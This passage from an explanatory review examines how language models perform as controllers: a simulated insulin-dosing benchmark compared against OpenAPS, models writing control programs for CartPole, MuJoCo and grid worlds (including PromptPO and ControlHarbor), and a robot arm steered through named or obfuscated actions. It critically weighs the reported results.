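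Suppose a patient spends 60% of the time in range and 3% below 70 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 36 mg/dL. The subscores are 60, 100 × (1 − 3/15) = 80 and 100 × 72/90 = 80. The total is 30 + 28 + 12 = 70.

Leelarathna, Thabit and colleagues introduced the score for real patients in *Evaluating glucose control with a novel Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index (COGI)*, using a wider target range of 3.9 to 10 mmol/L. They chose the weights by agreement among the investigators and list this as a limitation. One more percentage point of time below 70 mg/dL lowers the score by 2.3 points, as much as losing 4.7 percentage points of time in range does.

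### Five models and three baselines

| Controller | Decision interval | COGI | Time in range | Hypoglycemia | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.54 | 54.58 | 97.29 | 81.28 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.19 | 51.62 | 96.45 | 77.48 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.58 | 49.07 | 97.93 | 78.42 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.61 | 44.95 | 97.25 | 80.64 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.15 | 43.58 | 96.65 | 76.90 |
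| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.25 | 41.00 | 96.80 | 79.17 |
| Basal–bolus with extra rules | 15 min | 63.57 | 38.35 | 95.04 | 74.21 |
| Basal–bolus | 15 min | 61.16 | 33.82 | 94.54 | 74.42 |

The two basal–bolus controllers are weak baselines under these conditions. They follow a fixed basal schedule and calculate meal doses from the carbohydrate the patient reports, but under I2 the patient reports none. The extra rules for exercise and illness never apply, because the patient doesn't report those either.

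OpenAPS, the Open Source Artificial Pancreas System, is a much better test. People with diabetes use this free program to control their own insulin pumps. According to AndroidAPS's *How OpenAPS works*, it predicts where glucose will end up and adjusts insulin to bring that level to a target. If glucose is rising but enough insulin is already at work, it doesn't add extra, so its rules already guard against the most obvious danger in insulin dosing, which is giving too much.

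Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than OpenAPS. It did better than OpenAPS on all three subscores, so no choice of weights would reverse their order. GPT 6.1 Sol ranked just below OpenAPS. It did better on hypoglycemia and variability but worse on time in range, so different weights could put it ahead.

### How much the lead means

Opus's lead is 2.35 points. Most of it comes from time in range, where the difference amounts to about 43 minutes a day.

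Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for this lead and don't report how much it varied between tasks. In three cases they describe in detail, the difference between Opus and OpenAPS was +7.33, +24.22 and −18.83 points. If the differences over all 212 tasks had a standard deviation above about 17 points, a 95% confidence interval would include zero. The real interval would probably be wider, because this calculation treats the tasks as independent, but many of them share a scenario.

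The models' regular schedule was one decision an hour, while OpenAPS made one every 15 minutes. When Li and colleagues slowed OpenAPS to one decision an hour, its score fell to 63.20, below all five models. However, 15 minutes is slow for an open-source system of this kind, which the American Diabetes Association (2022) describes as adjusting insulin every five minutes. Shortening OpenAPS's interval from 30 minutes to 15 raised its score by 2.79 points, and a similar gain from shortening it to five would erase Opus's lead.

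A smaller experiment suggests that speed isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used a different pump and a faster insulin, and ran an OpenAPS-based controller every five minutes in three scenarios. It scored 71.77, 79.12 and 67.67. Opus scored 80.56, 80.22 and 74.67 without this controller and on its slower schedule. Combining the two, with Opus making the larger decisions, gave scores of 85.19, 82.75 and 74.51. Each figure comes from a single run.

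Opus also had more options than OpenAPS, which Li and colleagues describe as controlling only the insulin supply. Opus could check the sensor with a finger-prick blood test or give the patient sugar. Those options matter most when glucose is falling and insulin is already in the body, since a pump can't take insulin back out. A fairer comparison would give OpenAPS a few fixed rules for finger-prick tests and sugar.

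The target range may also have given the language models an advantage. Clinicians usually aim for more than 70% of the time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, as the *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* set out. The benchmark uses a much narrower band of 4 to 8 mmol/L. This is close to a newer clinical measure, "time in tight range", which the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* defines as 70 to 140 mg/dL (3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L). The language models' prompt included the 4 to 8 band and a request to prefer 5 to 6 mmol/L when this was safe. Li and colleagues don't state the target they gave OpenAPS. If it was higher, that setting would have reduced OpenAPS's time in range. A lower target might not have helped, though, because OpenAPS already did slightly worse than Opus on hypoglycemia. Li and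 colleagues don't report scores for the same glucose curves under the usual range, which would show whether the lead depends on the narrow one.

OpenAPS also did not run exactly as its users run it. Li and colleagues approximated two of its functions, the one that detects unannounced meals and the one that adapts to a patient's sensitivity to insulin. The absence of meal reports also makes glucose harder to control. In *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*, pigs on the same family of algorithms without meal announcements had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 58% of the time.

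Overall, Opus performed about as well as a good rule-based controller, which is impressive for a general-purpose model that makes far fewer decisions. But open-source insulin delivery has also been tested in real patients. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) describes a randomised trial with 97 adults and children, in which such a system raised the share of time that glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L from 61.2% to 71.2%. (The match between 71.2% and OpenAPS's COGI is a coincidence.) Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between DiabetSim and a real body limits how far their results apply to treating patients.

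### Finding the cause of a bad reading

Li and colleagues varied the information and the decision interval in two scenarios and ran Opus once for each combination. The table shows the COGI scores, except those for a 30-minute interval.

| Scenario | Information | Every 15 min | Every 60 min | Every 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking infusion site | I2: sensor and pump data | 62.10 | 55.19 | 51.59 |
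| Leaking infusion site | I1: meals added | 66.70 | 60.07 | 56.00 |
| Leaking infusion site | I0: written reports added | 97.80 | 98.38 | 99.71 |
| Mixed exercise | I2: sensor and pump data | 85.27 | 82.12 | 81.59 |
| Mixed exercise | I1: meals added | 98.78 | 96.29 | 92.55 |
| Mixed exercise | I0: written reports added | 98.84 | 97.86 | 94.39 |

With hourly decisions, full information raised the score by 43.2 points in the leak scenario and 15.7 in the exercise scenario. Under I2, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only 10.5 and 3.7 points, respectively, and used about 4.2 times as much input text as deciding hourly.

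In the leak scenario, most of the improvement came from the written reports. Opus kept glucose almost perfectly controlled with them, even when it acted only every two hours, but did badly without them, despite having the same medical knowledge and the same pump. So the hard part was working out what had gone wrong. If a report mentions a leak, the model only has to recall that a leaking infusion set needs replacing.

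In the detailed cases from the main test, all under I2, Opus sometimes worked out the cause and sometimes failed. In one, a 39-year-old woman skipped breakfast and lunch and exercised for long periods. Her glucose kept falling although little insulin was active, and Opus wrote that she might be exercising without reporting it. It gave carbohydrate and reduced the basal rate. She spent 2.55% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 6.13% under OpenAPS.

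In another case, a nine-year-old girl's glucose sensor read about 94 mg/dL when a finger-prick test showed 50. Opus gave her sugar, noted the sensor's error and tested again the next morning, when the sensor read 91 and the blood test 51. On the third morning, it reduced her insulin supply before her glucose began to fall. Opus's 24-point advantage came from this case.

Opus did much worse than OpenAPS with an adolescent girl whose infusion site leaked repeatedly. It attributed her high glucose to unreported food or a greater need for insulin, and took almost 13 hours to replace the infusion set, which restored insulin delivery from 15% to 100%. The leak returned on the second and third days, but Opus did not replace the set again. Over the three days it requested 60 boluses in at most 90 decisions. Her glucose was in range 10.65% of the time, compared with 44.56% under OpenAPS.

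Exercise and leaks are both well-known causes of odd glucose readings, so Opus could recall them. Identifying the right cause takes more than recall, because a leak and a large unreported meal can produce the same high reading. One way to tell them apart is to change the infusion set and see whether insulin starts to work. This had worked for Opus on the first day, but it did not apply the lesson when the same pattern came back.

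### What the agent learned about each patient

To measure learning, Li and colleagues ran Opus for seven days on each of six patient configurations and varied what information it could keep from one day to the next. The simulated patient's physical state carried over between days in every condition. The scores are averages over the six configurations.

| What the agent carried over | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 7 | Whole week |
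|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| Its notes | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Notes and a plan from an evening review | 72.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 78.7 |
| Notes, plan and feedback on earlier plans | 74.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 79.0 |

The first-day scores come closest to measuring prior knowledge. All four versions scored between 72.6 and 74.3, using what Opus knew about diabetes, the prescribed settings in the prompt and the feedback from that day. The version that lost its notes every night had hardly improved by the end of the week, when the version with notes and a daily plan scored 11.7 points higher. Since the weights and the patients were the same, this difference comes from information Opus collected during the week. The gain was mainly in time in range, because every version already had the maximum hypoglycemia subscore.

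Keeping notes raised the weekly score by 3.3 points, and adding an evening review raised it by another 4.3. In the review, Opus had to look back at how the patient had responded to treatment and use this to make a plan. The review needed additional model calls but no additional treatment decisions.

The samples are small, with one run for each patient and condition, and Li and colleagues did not run OpenAPS for the same week. It is also unclear what Opus learned. In the two successful three-day cases, glucose fell at about the same time every morning, so Opus could prepare for the next fall just by noting the hour, which a short program could also do. Learning how strongly a person responds to insulin is more useful, because that knowledge still applies when the daily routine changes.

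Two further experiments would help separate these possibilities. Moving the meals and exercise to different hours halfway through the week would show how much of the improvement depended on a fixed timetable. Giving Opus another patient's notes would show whether the notes contain facts about the individual or general advice that would help with any patient.

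## Controllers that the model writes as programs

In most of the systems described so far, a language model chose every action. A model can instead write the whole policy once as a computer program, which then runs without the model. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on Atari video games. A program written by Claude Haiku 4.5 took 11.4 microseconds to pick a move, while a language model that picked each move itself took 1.29 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. A walking robot needs a new command about every hundredth of a second, so only the program would be fast enough.

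Engineers have long written controllers by hand. The 2026 essay *Learning Beyond Gradients* argues that many of these hand-written rules were useful but took too much work to maintain, and that coding agents, which write and test software on their own, reduce that work. A written program also lets people read the rule directly, whereas in the traffic-light example they had to infer it from a list of choices. But the code doesn't show how the model arrived at the rule.

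The simplest useful program of this kind is a proportional controller, which works like the heating rules in GPT-4's office prompt. Suppose that a cart should stop at the 2-metre mark on a track:

```python
def controller(position, speed):
    force = 0.5 * (2.0 - position)
    return force
```

At 1.2 metres the force is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 newtons, and at 1.8 metres it is 0.1. The cart is still moving when it reaches the mark, so it rolls past. Subtracting 0.3 × speed from the force corrects the overshoot. If the cart passes 1.8 metres at 0.6 metres per second, the force becomes 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 newtons, and the cart brakes before it reaches the mark.

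Whoever writes such a program has to choose its form (which quantities matter and how they combine) and its numbers, here 0.5 and 0.3. Textbooks cover the form, but the right numbers depend on the cart's weight and its motor's strength, so someone usually has to find them by trial.

### Balancing a pole on a cart

CartPole is a standard exercise in which a program keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. The program receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. It earns one point for each step before the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, up to 500.

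In *LangProp*, Ishida, Corrado and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to write a controller for CartPole. Its first program scored 9.9. When the pole was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of vertical, the program returned 0, with the comment "take no action". But in CartPole, 0 means push left, and there is no action for doing nothing. The program therefore kept pushing left until the pole had tipped more than 0.1 radians to the right. The prompt had included the official description of the actions.

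Ishida and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 revise its programs. In each round, their software picked the three best programs, showed the model where each had done worst, and asked for three new versions of each. In nine of ten runs, a program reached the maximum of 500 within ten rounds and 10,000 steps of simulated balancing, while PPO needed about 80,000 steps. The successful program they print adds terms for the speed of the pole and the speed of the cart to the proportional rule.

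Models newer than GPT-3.5 have done much better on the first attempt. *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2025) tested five open models on two altered versions of CartPole, so that a memorised program would not work unchanged. One version renamed the actions from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. The other also rescaled all the readings to run from −50 to 50. Each model described a strategy, turned it into if-then rules and then into Python, and had up to 100 rounds to improve it. The table shows average scores over ten runs.

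| Model | Renamed actions: first program | Renamed actions: best program | Also rescaled: first program | Also rescaled: best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b | 344.32 | 500.00 | 245.99 | 500.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.45 | 484.46 | 71.24 | 495.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.05 | 425.31 | 18.31 | 500.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 12.60 | 495.78 | 18.57 | 472.46 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 8.78 | 429.50 | 41.54 | 415.19 |

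OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b wrote a perfect controller on its first attempt in four of ten runs when only the actions were renamed, but in none when the readings were changed too. On the second version, its first programs scored from 9.8 to 486.1 points.

Carvalho and Nolfi argue that the low first scores and steady improvement show that the models were solving the problem rather than recalling memorised solutions. The low first scores do show that most models couldn't produce a finished program straight away. But a model that remembers the standard solution only has to change two labels and adjust a few numbers, so the models could also have improved by recalling that solution and tuning it.

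In one run, Qwen2.5's first program had most of the right ideas but combined them badly. It had sensible rules for the pole's angle, both speeds and the edges of the track, but their order meant that only the angle rules ever ran, and it scored 49.85. Revised versions used the pole's turning speed and gave it priority over the angle, and the scores rose to 116.1, 296.55 and 500.

Interface details also caused problems, as they had for the household planners of 2022. In a separate task with a motor-driven pendulum, a smaller model did substantially better after Carvalho and Nolfi told it whether positive or negative actions turned the pendulum clockwise.

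Newer models can sometimes write working controllers without practice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-6 Astra write programs for six tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as putting one object next to another. The model could read the simulator's source code, but it had no recorded examples and could not run its programs in the simulator. Each of the six programs succeeded in all 100 of its test episodes. This was zero-shot in the strict sense, but the source code contained an exact description of how the world worked.

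### PromptPO

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, whose glucose result came up earlier, developed a general method for writing and revising policies, called Prompted Policy Optimization, or PromptPO. They ran it with Gemini 3 Pro on 19 tasks. The model receives Python code that describes the observations, the available actions and the reward. It doesn't receive the dynamics, meaning the rules for how the environment responds to an action. The method then works as follows:

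1. The model writes a function that sums up an episode in a few statistics, such as the lowest and average values of quantities that affect the reward.
2. It writes ten candidate policies.
3. The software runs each candidate and adds up its rewards. This total is the return.
4. The software shows the model the candidate with the highest return, and the model writes three or four sentences comparing it with earlier attempts.
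5. The model receives these comments and the best programs from all earlier rounds, and writes new candidates.

If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. It never gets a full step-by-step record of what happened, because Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspected that current models would struggle to reason about hundreds or thousands of steps.

PromptPO matched or beat the best RL algorithm tested in 15 of the 19 environments. In 11, it needed less than a tenth as many environment steps.

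Three of the tasks resemble practical control problems. In one, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 2 diabetes every five minutes for 20 days. In another, it sets the acceleration of self-driving cars as they merge onto a highway. On both tasks, PromptPO's final policies beat PPO's within the training budget. In the third, the policy chooses among four levels of lockdown in a simulated Covid-19 pandemic, balancing health against the economy. PromptPO was more than 60 times as sample-efficient as PPO on this task.

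The model solved all three with sets of rules that it adjusted from round to round. PPO was the only baseline on these tasks, so the results don't show whether the model's rules were better than an expert's. That comparison matters most for the glucose task, where the rule-based OpenAPS outscored four of the five language models in the DiabAgent study.

### The trouble with joint torques

PromptPO did worse than RL on four of six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robots. The four tasks involved a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged "cheetah" and a pole on a cart. PromptPO matched RL on a swimming robot, but took many more steps to do so, and it learned to move a two-jointed arm in fewer steps than RL. An action in these tasks is a set of torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints. On all four tasks with a robot arm whose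 actions were movements of the gripper instead of torques, PromptPO was more sample-efficient than RL.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the model has difficulty with fine-grained continuous control. The distinction between a controller's form and its numbers helps to explain why. The model wrote a proportional controller for every robotics task and adjusted it after each round. This is manageable when the controller has only two numbers to adjust, but a running robot has several joints that affect one another, and a small timing error can make it fall.

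Ahmed and colleagues divided the work accordingly. On ten MuJoCo tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formulas for quantities that might matter, such as the robot's posture, its forward speed or a regular rhythm. A search program then found the numbers. The controller is

action = W φ(o, t),

where φ(o, t) is the list of quantities computed from the observation *o* and the time *t*, and W is a table of weights. With 20 quantities and six motors, W would contain 120 numbers. The search program changes the weights slightly at random, runs the robot, and moves the weights in the directions that raised the return.

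The cheetah learned to run 212.55 metres in 1,000 steps, averaging 4.25 metres per second. Other results were less impressive than their returns suggest. The humanoid earned a return of 472.92 while drifting 0.44 metres backwards, because the reward included points for every step without a fall. The hopper moved only 1.46 metres. Random search was already known to do well on such tasks with much simpler formulas. Ahmed and colleagues do not report running it without the model's formulas, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

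*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 do all the work of building a controller. Each agent had an hour to write it as a single Python file, without neural networks or internet access. The agent could test its controller as often as time allowed and write its own search programs. To pass, the controller had to meet a distance target and earn at least 90% of a trained RL policy's return on 40 starting conditions the agent had not seen.

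| Robot | Sessions that passed | Return of the RL policy | Best return from a written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 of 9 | 3,532 | 3,450 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3 of 9 | 4,701 | 5,265 |
| Humanoid | 3 of 9 | 5,579 | 6,315 |

Written programs can control joint torques about as well as RL, or better, but most sessions failed. The agents that passed on the hopper and the walker mostly used a simple formula and found its parameters with a search program they wrote. On the humanoid, they used published walking methods, including SIMBICON, a 2007 design that steps through a few target poses and moves the swinging leg to keep its balance. In 176 of the 199 sessions on the three robots, the agents used one of six established methods.

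Many successful programs were also fragile. The best hopper program fell in every test when Wei and colleagues made the body heavier, the ground more slippery, the motors weaker or gravity stronger. All three humanoid programs failed with motors 20% weaker. When the task itself required the humanoid to cope with such changes, two of nine sessions succeeded at the full RL return, both with SIMBICON. An RL policy trained with varied physics and pushes failed that test. Another, whose training also included noise and delays, could withstand pushes of 100 newtons, which none of the agents' programs could do reliably.

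The agents used better models than PromptPO and could run their own experiments and searches. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, but Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that trial runs matter. They gave GPT-6 Astra the simulator's source code and recordings of MuJoCo robots in motion, but did not let it run the programs it wrote. Its average score was 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best RL method that learned from the same kind of recordings.

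When GPT-6 Astra could practise, its prior knowledge saved much more practice on some tasks than on others. On a spacecraft-landing task, it reached PPO's level in 20,316 steps, about 99% fewer than the 2,133,333 PPO needed. On a task with a two-legged walker, it needed 529,773 steps, about 16% fewer than PPO's 633,333.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) applies the approach outside robotics, with an agent that writes and revises programs to control fluid flow. Wei and colleagues report that these programs matched or beat RL with neural networks on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

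### Planning in randomly generated grids

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill built NoiseWorld to test the model on worlds that were not described in its training data. It consists of five random 10 × 10 grids. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 100 moves to reach the bottom right. It loses one point for each move and gains 1,000 for reaching the goal.

Some cells are walls, some have a chance of holding the agent in place, some have a chance of sending it back to the start, and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000 points. The model received the layout as a grid of numbers, with a different number for each type of cell, but no explanation of what the numbers meant.

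Without any instruction to plan, the model wrote programs that ran planning algorithms before every move. Some used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route. Others used value iteration, which calculates how much reward the agent can expect from each cell onwards:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of cell *s*, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that move *a* leads to cell s′, and R is the reward for that move. The program starts with a guess for the value of every cell and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. If the agent's attempts to leave a cell succeed only a quarter of the time, leaving takes four moves on average instead of one, so a detour that adds two moves is better. The formula needs these probabilities, which the model didn't have, so the programs estimated them from earlier moves.

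On three grids, PromptPO and the best RL algorithm both came close to the best possible return, but PromptPO needed far fewer steps. Its best programs came from the first round, before any revision. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that the model may have a prior over solution methods, which would let it guess what kind of algorithm will work even in an unfamiliar world.

The choice of algorithm supports this, because planning suits a grid and a proportional controller suits a ball rolling through a maze. But grids with walls and a goal are also a standard textbook example for value iteration. Although NoiseWorld hides what its cells do, the model may have recognised a familiar type of exercise and recalled the method that goes with it.

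Wei and colleagues found something similar with a less common machine, a soft arm bent by air pressure. All 27 sessions passed, using the same basic design, which is the usual one in soft-robot research. Such a prior can also mislead the model. Gemini tended to write proportional controllers for robots, including in the MuJoCo tasks on which it failed, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill note that it may be limiting itself to one kind of policy.

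Neither PromptPO nor any RL algorithm solved the other two grids, where the agent gets the reward at the goal only if it has first visited two special cells in the right order. An agent that goes straight to the goal ends the episode without the reward, and the outcome gives no hint about the special cells. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model about this requirement on one of the grids, it wrote a nearly optimal program. The model could plan the route but hadn't discovered the rule. Similarly, Opus in the DiabAgent study controlled glucose well once a report mentioned the leak.

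PromptPO did worse than RL only in four MuJoCo environments, so the headline count of 15 environments in which it "matched or exceeded" RL must include these two grids, where every method failed. It did at least as well as a successful RL policy in at most 13.

### Recall, head starts and feedback

In one case, the model clearly used a memorised answer. In Point Maze, where a force moves a ball through a maze, the model had no internet access but reproduced the layout of a standard maze from public documentation. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with a new one, PromptPO still matched the best RL algorithm. They also used a language model to search the other programs for signs of copying.

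The model couldn't have memorised the layouts of the new maze and the random grids. The other 13 environments are public, so it may have read about good controllers for them. Such reading can't have been enough by itself to produce good controllers, because the MuJoCo tasks are among the most widely used in the field and PromptPO did badly on most of them.

A second objection is that the RL algorithms started from nothing, while Gemini had learned from a vast amount of human writing. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reply that the unequal comparison is deliberate, because they want to know how much practice pretraining can replace, and that an engineer can use whichever method works. That is a good answer for an engineer choosing a tool, but it doesn't show that a language model learns more from the same experience. Counting only steps in the environment also leaves out the computation needed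 to train and run the model.

PromptPO is also zero-shot only in its first round. Even then, the software runs ten programs and keeps the one with the highest return, so the reported result is better than a typical first attempt. With five programs per round instead of ten, the final results were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill present PromptPO as a way to optimise policies and do not claim that it works without feedback.

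It is harder to tell whether later rounds succeed because the model understands its mistakes or because it makes many attempts and the software keeps the best. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) had GPT-4o choose every move in simple games such as blackjack, and included a useful check that replaced the true rewards in the prompt with random ones. A model that plays equally well with false rewards must be relying on what it already knew. The same check would work for PromptPO if the model's prompt contained false returns while the software still selected programs by their true ones.

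Ahmed and colleagues' Atari results contain evidence for both explanations. Across 360 episodes, 72% of the programs scored below the best one so far in their run, and 28% scored more than 25% lower than the program just before them. The best program appeared after a median of five episodes out of 20. Much of the progress therefore came from keeping a good program when later changes made it worse.

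One revision does look like the result of a diagnosis. In the table-tennis game Pong, a program moved its paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle kept arriving late. After reading a record of the game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18. However, the prompt already contained a warning that a policy based on where things are "will act too late", along with advice to anticipate and a suggestion to use velocities for this.

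## Moving a robot arm with named actions

PromptPO handled gripper movements better than joint torques. Gripper movements are easier to command partly because ordinary software can calculate which joint angles put the gripper in a given place (inverse kinematics). They also have everyday names, so a model that finds "left" and "down" in a list of actions can guess what each one does before trying it. In 2026, researchers tested how much a model relies on such names by replacing them with meaningless symbols.

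### GPT-4 writes a path

In 2023, many roboticists assumed that language models could plan a robot's task but not its movements, because the models had learned from text and not from handling objects. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, 2024) tested this assumption with GPT-4 and a real robot arm. The arm attempted 30 tasks five times each. The tasks came from earlier robotics papers and included opening a bottle cap and wiping a plate with a sponge.

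GPT-4 passed an object's name to separate vision software, which found the object in a photograph from the robot's wrist camera and returned its position, orientation and size. GPT-4 itself received no images. It then described the steps in words and wrote a Python program to compute the path, a long list of gripper positions, each with an angle of rotation, plus commands to open or close the gripper. A standard controller moved the arm through the whole list without any new observations.

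One task was to trace a circle 10 cm wide, centred 30 cm in front of the robot. A correct program must halve the width to get the radius and compute points such as x = 0.05 cos θ and y = 0.3 + 0.05 sin θ, in metres, as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees. On intricate shapes like this one, GPT-4 succeeded in 60% of attempts when it wrote code and 10% when it had to list the positions itself, so it evidently knew the right formula more often than it could do the arithmetic.

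The prompt contained no worked examples and no ready-made motions such as "pick up". Kwon and colleagues did include a lot of general advice, telling GPT-4 to think step by step, decide when to lower the gripper, choose which part of an object to hold, and avoid obstacles. They developed this advice in response to the model's mistakes and checked its effect on five of the same 30 tasks, so the prompt may suit those tasks somewhat better than new ones.

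Success rates varied a lot between tasks. The robot failed all five attempts to pick up a bowl because GPT-4 aimed for the middle instead of the rim. When GPT-4 could review how the bowl had moved and plan again, one attempt in five succeeded. In a simulation that supplied exact object positions, GPT-4 averaged a 57.3% success rate over the 30 tasks. Code as Policies, an earlier method whose prompt had 77 worked examples and a set of ready-made motions, averaged 22.0%. This earlier method was almost perfect at the simple pick-and-place tasks that its examples covered, but could not do the more complex ones.

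Inaccurate gripper positions or angles caused 48.3% of GPT-4's failures. Another 25.9% came from faulty plans, such as closing the gripper before lowering it to the object.

### One small move at a time

GPT-4's path ran to the end even if the object had slipped. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, instead had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, steer the arm in small steps and check the result. At the start of a task, the model writes a plan with stages such as grasp, lift, move and release. The system then repeats this cycle:

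1. One camera photographs the table and another, on the robot's wrist, takes a close-up. Software adds a few lines of text, including the gripper's height above the table and the latest moves.
2. The model checks whether the current stage of the plan is complete.
3. It chooses one of nine actions: MV_FWD, MV_BACK, MV_LEFT, MV_RIGHT, MV_UP, MV_DOWN, GRASP, RELEASE or DONE.
4. An ordinary program turns the choice into motion. A move covers 2 cm if the wrist camera shows the target and 4 cm if it doesn't. The program blocks moves that would take the gripper outside its permitted space.

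While the target is still far away, the model can also list several moves at once.

The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training on the tasks. The robot tried ten times to put each of five objects on a plate and ten times to put it in a bowl, and it succeeded in 89 of the 100 attempts. The next-best system, which writes robot programs, succeeded in 57. π0.5, a model trained on robot data to output movements directly, succeeded in 39, even though Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned it on demonstrations from their own robots. The gap was widest with a chess piece, which Gemini placed correctly in all 20 attempts and π0.5 in two. Gemini did worst at putting a banana in the bowl, succeeding in six of ten attempts, while the program-writing system succeeded in eight.

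### The steering rule in the prompt

The prompt already contains much of the policy, as it did in the traffic study with its advice about long queues. Once the target is visible in the wrist camera, the model must find the direction in which the target is furthest from the gripper and move that way. If the target is to the gripper's left, the correct move is MV_LEFT, and if it is roughly centred between the fingers, MV_DOWN. Other rules cover when to grasp and release, and forbid reversing the previous move.

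A short program could follow these rules if it were given the target's position in the picture. So in these simple tasks, Gemini's main contributions were recognising the objects, judging their positions and dividing the task into stages.

Chen and colleagues removed or changed some parts of the scaffold to measure what they added. On the five tasks with the plate, the full system succeeded in 96% of attempts. Without the plan, the success rate fell to 60%, and the robot often dragged objects towards the plate without lifting them. Without the software that detects an empty gripper and sends the model back to the grasping stage, the rate was 72%. Giving models more time to reason mainly reduced the number of moves and had little effect on success.

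Some harder tasks required more than the steering rule. Gemini succeeded in 85% of attempts at two tasks, finding a block hidden under one of three cups and arranging scattered letters to spell "SHOW". After receiving a video of someone putting three objects away in the right order, which no direction rule specifies, it did the same in all 20 attempts.

### Taking away the names

To find out what made the named actions work, Chen and colleagues varied how the prompt presented the six movements. The prompt used either meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, with or without explanations of what each action physically does. Gemini tried to put a block or a banana on a plate 20 times under each of the four conditions.

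| | With written explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names | The default version | Usable, but less efficient |
| Arbitrary symbols | Nearly as good as the default | 1 success in 20 |

When the prompt explained the symbols, Gemini only had to follow a stated rule. If the prompt defines a symbol as a move to the left, the model can look up that symbol whenever the arm needs to go left, so the name adds little.

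Given only the action names, the model had to infer which action suited each target position. "MV_LEFT" suggests a direction but doesn't specify whose left, and "MV_FWD" is more ambiguous. The default prompt calls for MV_FWD when the target is near the bottom of the picture, but someone who had only the name might expect it to mean towards the top. One wrong move would reveal the mistake, so a model could recover, but it would need extra steps. This may be why names alone worked less efficiently, though Chen and colleagues don't analyse the errors.

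When the symbols were unexplained, Gemini had to work out by experiment what each one did. It tried the symbols, compared the observations before and after each move, and recorded its conclusions. Only 23.3% of these were correct, or about 28 of 120 (six symbols in each of 20 episodes). Matching the six symbols to six directions at random would get one right per episode on average, or 20 in total, so Gemini did barely better than guessing.

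Without the explanations, Gemini failed because it did not learn from its own trials what the controls did. The symbols themselves were not the obstacle, since Gemini used them successfully when it had the explanations. It could also recognise the block and steer towards it.

The difference between 1 success in 20 and a nearly perfect default is too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain smaller differences, such as 20 successes versus 18. The tasks were also so easy that Gemini had completed all 20 attempts at them in the main test, which leaves little room for meaningful names to show an advantage. On a harder task, names might matter more even with explanations.

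In the default prompt, the rules that connect actions to directions also include when to use each action, so removing them would take away steering advice as well as the actions' meanings. Chen and colleagues print only the default prompt, so it is unclear how much of this advice remained in the other versions. Gemini still performed usably with names alone, which suggests that it could steer without the advice.

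The experiment obfuscated only the controls. The block was still called a block, and the photographs were unchanged, so the experiment can't show how much Gemini relied on ordinary knowledge about picking things up.

### Why the experiments failed

The effect of a move is hard to identify from the camera images. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so when the gripper moves left, it stays in the same place in the picture and the table appears to shift right. In the other camera's picture, the gripper can appear lower either because it moved down or because it moved towards the camera. Trying each symbol several times would help, but each trial uses one of the 50 steps allowed per episode, and the default version needed about 30 for the task itself.

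Vision may not be the whole explanation, however. Chen and colleagues write that they kept the rest of the scaffold fixed. If this included the text giving the gripper's height, Gemini could have identified the symbols for up and down by comparing two numbers. Getting those two symbols right every time would have produced a score of at least 33%, which is higher than its actual score.

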